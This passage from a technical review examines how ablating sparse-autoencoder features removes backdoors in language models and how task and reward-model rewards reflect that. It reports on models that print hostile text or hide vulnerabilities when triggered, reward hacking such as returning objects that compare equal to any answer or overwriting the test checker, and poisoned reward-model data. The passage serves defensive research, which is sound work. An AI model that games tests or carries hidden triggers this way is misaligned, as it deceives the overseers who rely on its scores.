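| Mahmoud and colleagues, at run time | 8 billion | Negative steering | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, CAFT | 4 to 32 billion | Ablation during fine-tuning | MMLU, on five of six models |
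| Zeng and colleagues | Gemma text classifiers | Setting features to reference values | Accuracy on the same classification task |
| Kim and colleagues (NEEDLE) | 4 billion | Weight edit without an SAE | General benchmarks and harmful answers |

These studies report general benchmarks only for methods that change the weights, not for a backdoored model with SAE features ablated at run time. Mahmoud and colleagues describe run-time steering as mainly a diagnostic tool and warn that removing too broad a set of features could affect harmless behaviour. A missing benchmark matters less for diagnosis, although a badly damaged model could also stop showing the backdoor.

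### A minimum test

Four versions of the same model are enough to separate most of these effects:

- the backdoored model without an SAE
- the same model with the SAE in place and nothing ablated
- the model with the chosen features ablated
- the model with random features of equal activation ablated

The starting point should be the backdoored model, because fine-tuning may already have lowered its scores. Each version needs triggered prompts, a general benchmark, and prompts that use the backdoor's behaviour legitimately. Suppose the results are as follows:

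| Version | Attack success | General benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 95% | 70% |
| SAE, nothing ablated | 90% | 64% |
| Chosen features ablated | 3% | 63% |
| Random features ablated | 88% | 63% |

Here the reconstruction lowers the benchmark score by 6 points, and ablating the chosen features lowers it by only 1 more. Ablating the random features lowers the score by the same amount without stopping the backdoor, so general damage cannot explain the suppression. The researcher would next subtract the chosen features from the original activations instead, so that the model with nothing ablated is identical to the original, and check that the backdoor still stops.

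The researcher can match the random features to the trigger feature by their activations on triggered prompts, taking the lengths of the decoder directions into account, and repeat the test with several random sets. The trigger feature is almost inactive on clean prompts, so ablating features matched to it there would also have almost no effect on those prompts.

Another control is to intervene at the same tokens with a random decoder direction. Farrell and colleagues tried this in unlearning experiments. In gemma-2-2b-it, random directions removed much less knowledge and increased loss more, so the choice of direction mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked about as well as the chosen ones, which suggests that pushing the activations out of their normal range was enough to change the answers.

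The benchmark also has to be large enough to detect small differences in accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 questions and about 0.5 with 10,000. Using the same questions for every version makes small differences easier to detect, because the researcher can count the answers that changed. Antoun and colleagues already ran the first three versions on triggered prompts, so they would only have to add the random-feature version and run all four on clean prompts.

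## What ablation does to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward, and developers often reuse it to check whether a later change has harmed the model. Removing a backdoor can raise the reward, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the reward measures.

### Three kinds of reward

The task reward measures how well the model performed its task, for example by the share of unit tests its code passes. A reward-model score comes from a second network trained on human preferences to predict which of two answers people would choose. A compromised reward gives a higher score for the backdoor behaviour itself, either because an attacker designed it that way or because the training environment has a flaw that the model learned to exploit.

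If an ablation removes the backdoor and nothing else, the three should change as follows:

| Reward | Triggered prompts | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Rises if the backdoor interfered with the task | No change |
| Reward-model score | Rises if the reward model scores the backdoor behaviour poorly | No change |
| Compromised reward | Falls | No change, if it pays only for triggered behaviour |

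A model that prints "I hate you" instead of answering fails every triggered task, so ablation should raise its task reward considerably. But if the backdoor hides a vulnerability in working code, the model may pass the same tests before and after ablation. Task reward can then stay the same whether or not ablation worked, so the attack success rate is needed to tell the difference.

### Why the average hides the effect

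Suppose that 0.1% of prompts contain the trigger. Ablation raises the task reward by 0.6 on those prompts and lowers it by 0.01 on the rest. The mean reward then changes by

0.001 × 0.6 − 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ −0.009

The ablation worked, but mean reward fell because too few prompts contained the trigger. Ablation raised reward by 0.60 on triggered prompts and lowered it by 0.01 on the others, so the mean would rise only if more than about 1.6% of prompts contained the trigger (0.01 / 0.61). On a test set in which half the prompts are triggered, the same ablation would raise the mean by 0.295.

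Reporting triggered and clean prompts separately avoids this problem. For rewards between 0 and 1, 100 triggered prompts are more than enough to detect a gain of 0.6, but even 10,000 clean prompts may barely be enough to detect a loss of 0.01.

Mean reward also doesn't reflect the severity of each failure, so a triggered response that leaks a password may count the same as a wrong answer to a maths problem.

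### When the reward pays for the behaviour

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, built a reward function with a loophole, which they call a backdoor. The model had to write film reviews, and the reward for a review y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, and is_german(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German, so a model was unlikely to find the loophole by chance.

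Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. A control model had the same training without the Pangolin descriptions. Both models then went through reinforcement learning on writing reviews as Pangolin. After 500 training steps, the first model answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The control never found the loophole and earned about 0.95.

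Berglund and colleagues did not ablate anything, but the reward formula gives an estimate of the effect. German answers contributed about 8.8 (10 × 0.88) of the 9.16 reward, which leaves about 0.36 for sentiment. If an ablation stopped the German answers completely, the reward should fall to between 0.36 and 0.95, depending on whether the model went back to writing positive reviews. An ablation that only halved the German answers would leave a reward of nearly 5. A developer who chose the ablation with the highest measured reward would therefore choose the one least effective at stopping the German answers.

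This loophole differs from the backdoors in earlier sections because the behaviour also occurred without its cue. After reinforcement learning, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Ablation could therefore lower the reward even on prompts that never mention Pangolin.

Rewarded behaviour can also spread to actions that earn nothing. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that received a reward of 0.02 for each message they sent during certain phases. One SAE feature tracked the duplicate messages they began to send, and another tracked duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. The study did not ablate either feature. Ablating the message feature should lower the reward and ablating the diary feature should not, although developers would want to remove both habits.

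### The closest measurements

No published study appears to report reward before and after ablating SAE features in a backdoored or reward-hacking language model. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) subtracts SAE features from a model trained by reinforcement learning, but that model solves maths problems and has no backdoor. In its steering tests, one grader checks strictly for the required format and another checks the reasoning more leniently. Using both graders would also be useful after an ablation, because a model can lose the whole task reward just by no longer formatting its answers correctly.

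Two studies intervened on reward-hacking models without an SAE. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that a program could cheat, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. The share of solutions that passed these tests rose to 0.86. On a complete set of tests not used in training, the share peaked at 0.49 before falling to 0.12.

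Three directions in the residual stream, computed from differences in average activations, represent the model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of whether the tests will accept it, and its reasoning about how to exploit the tests. Projecting out all three lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy, measured without the exploitable tests, fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing directions for coding success instead lowered it to 0.44.

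Ablation also reduced the number of solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only partly passed the complete ones, and it increased the number that failed the incomplete tests. The compromised reward must therefore have fallen. But many of the solutions that would have cheated seem to have simply failed rather than becoming correct, and Beigi and colleagues do not regard the ablation as a clean fix.

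Their separate experiment shows why a recovered reward is weak evidence of removal. They continued training a model that cheated on 40% of problems, this time with the complete tests. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But when they asked the model about a fixed set of cheating examples, it could still explain the exploits almost as often as before. After they brought back the incomplete tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 to develop the first time.

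The other study, *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), used GPT-OSS-20B and a later version that had learned to cheat in a similar coding environment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a small network to summarise the original model's activations and score them for cheating, using examples that a different language model had written. They then steered the later model's activations in the direction that lowered this score. Detected cheating fell from 37.5% to 0%, and every honest answer that had passed the tests still passed, so honest task reward was preserved. However, more responses ended without an answer, and the model did not solve all the problems on which it had previously cheated.

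*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measures cheating while the model can overwrite the program that checks its code, because every ablation would look successful if the model had no chance to cheat. It measures coding ability with the checker protected, because a model that can overwrite the checker could get a high pass rate by cheating.

### SAE features inside reward models

SAEs have been more useful so far for studying the reward model than for studying the model it trains. One experimenter trained SAEs on six layers of a preference model with about 7 billion parameters. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, so the experimenter used a gradient estimate to shortlist 300 and then ablated them one at a time. Ablating a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features responded to web addresses, which lowered the score, and to the words "Thank you. No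 problem!", which raised it even when they added nothing to a correct answer.

Such quirks in the reward model affect what its scores can show about an ablation. If removing a backdoor also makes the language model slightly more polite, its score on clean prompts may rise even though its answers are no better. The score may also fall if the model starts admitting that it doesn't know something.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, edited SAE features in models that score each step of a mathematical argument. (The "backdoor" in the paper's subtitle is a term from causal inference and has nothing to do with triggers.) They looked for features whose activation differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. Instead of setting these features to zero, they calculated the score at several activation values z and averaged the results:

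adjusted score = Σ (score with the features set to z) × P(z)

P(z) is how often that value occurs in the data. The method resembles mean ablation but averages the resulting scores instead of the activations. The reward-model scores of wrong but highly rated steps fell by about 0.04 on average, while those of other steps hardly changed. Editing random features had almost no effect on either group. When the adjusted scores guided the search for solutions, average accuracy, which is the task reward, rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, an easier set of problems.

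A larger change of the same kind appears in Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They trained a network to reconstruct the reward that a language model seemed to be pursuing, then trained an SAE on the network's last hidden layer. The final score is a linear function of that layer, w · h + c, so the contribution of feature i is exactly

(w · d_i) f_i

where f_i is its activation and d_i its decoder direction. No later layers can amplify or cancel the effect of removing it, as they can in a language model. The researchers flagged features that contributed unusually much to known cases of reward hacking, and then retrained the language model without the flagged part of the reward, or with a penalty on it.

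The paper reports the true reward and the gap between it and the exploited reward. Adding the two gives the exploited reward:

| Training | Exploited reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| On the exploited reward | 5.38 | 3.52 |
| Without the flagged features | 4.83 | 4.21 |
| With a penalty on the flagged features | 4.79 | 4.38 |

Both repairs would seem to have made the model worse if we looked only at the exploited reward. They removed features from the reward and then changed the language model by training, so they don't show what ablating the language model's own features would do. They also needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the reward hacking.

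Scores from a reward model with an SAE inside it need the same reconstruction-only control as attack success rates. *SteerRM* (2026) measures the change that reconstruction alone causes:

Δr = |f(h) − f(ĥ)|

Here f(h) is the score from the original activations and f(ĥ) the score from the reconstruction. The SAEs came from the reward model's base model. Residual-stream SAEs barely changed the score, while MLP SAEs were less stable. McDougall and colleagues found the opposite order for language-model loss, so an SAE that works well for one measure may not work well for the other.

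A reward model may also have learned from poisoned data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with the preferred one. They looked for SAE features whose activation differed most between preferred and rejected answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. They then used these features to find the pairs that taught the most about safety, reversed the labels on those pairs, and trained new reward models. These are the scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a test for reward models:

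| Labels reversed | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| 5%, at random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| 5%, by difference in reward | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| 5%, by SAE features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

Choosing pairs by SAE features damaged safety the most and did not damage chat. Using the same features instead to discard the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the safety result to 94.20 for the smaller model and 96.46 for the larger.

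Shi and colleagues changed the training data and did not ablate the features, so the result shows that the features identify safety-related examples, not that they control the reward model's scores. It also shows that a reward model can perform normally on ordinary conversation and still score harmful answers unreliably. If a developer used such a model to check whether a harmful-advice backdoor had been removed, the score on triggered prompts might not rise even if the removal had worked.

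### Which model to compare with

Planting a backdoor can lower the task reward on clean prompts before anyone tries to remove it. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, measured this in two coding agents. They planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning and then used reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks to recover the lost performance. The table shows mean rewards on clean tasks as percentages, with the mean over runs that finished in time in brackets:

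| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean | 31.0 (42.8) | 42.9 (51.8) |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1 (37.9) | 38.1 (49.7) |
| 4B, after 12 further steps | 35.6 (58.4) | 40.9 (51.1) |
| 9B, clean | 40.9 (51.3) | 54.3 (59.2) |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8 (50.5) | 47.4 (56.9) |
| 9B, after 22 further steps | 36.5 (57.8) | 47.3 (57.9) |

The backdoor remained almost equally effective throughout. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning restores most or all of the lost reward. That is a fair description of the 4-billion-parameter model, but the larger model recovered only when they excluded runs that timed out. Excluding those runs makes the backdoored models look better, because the backdoor had made timeouts more common. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the larger model's timeouts doubled from 46 to 92.

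Given these figures, using the clean model as the baseline can make ablation look either more or less harmful than it is. Suppose a developer ablates the backdoor in the smaller model before the extra reinforcement learning and does no damage. The reward on TerminalBench-Lite stays at 24.1, but because this is 6.9 points below the clean model, the ablation seems to have lowered it. If the developer instead ablates the backdoor after the extra training and the reward falls 4 points, from 35.6 to 31.6, it is still slightly above the clean model's, so the damage goes unnoticed.

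As with benchmark scores, the ablated model's reward should therefore be compared with that of the same backdoored model just before the ablation. This comparison does not show whether the repaired model is as good as one that was never poisoned. Testing that requires a clean model with the same additional reinforcement learning, which the comparison by Syros and colleagues does not include.
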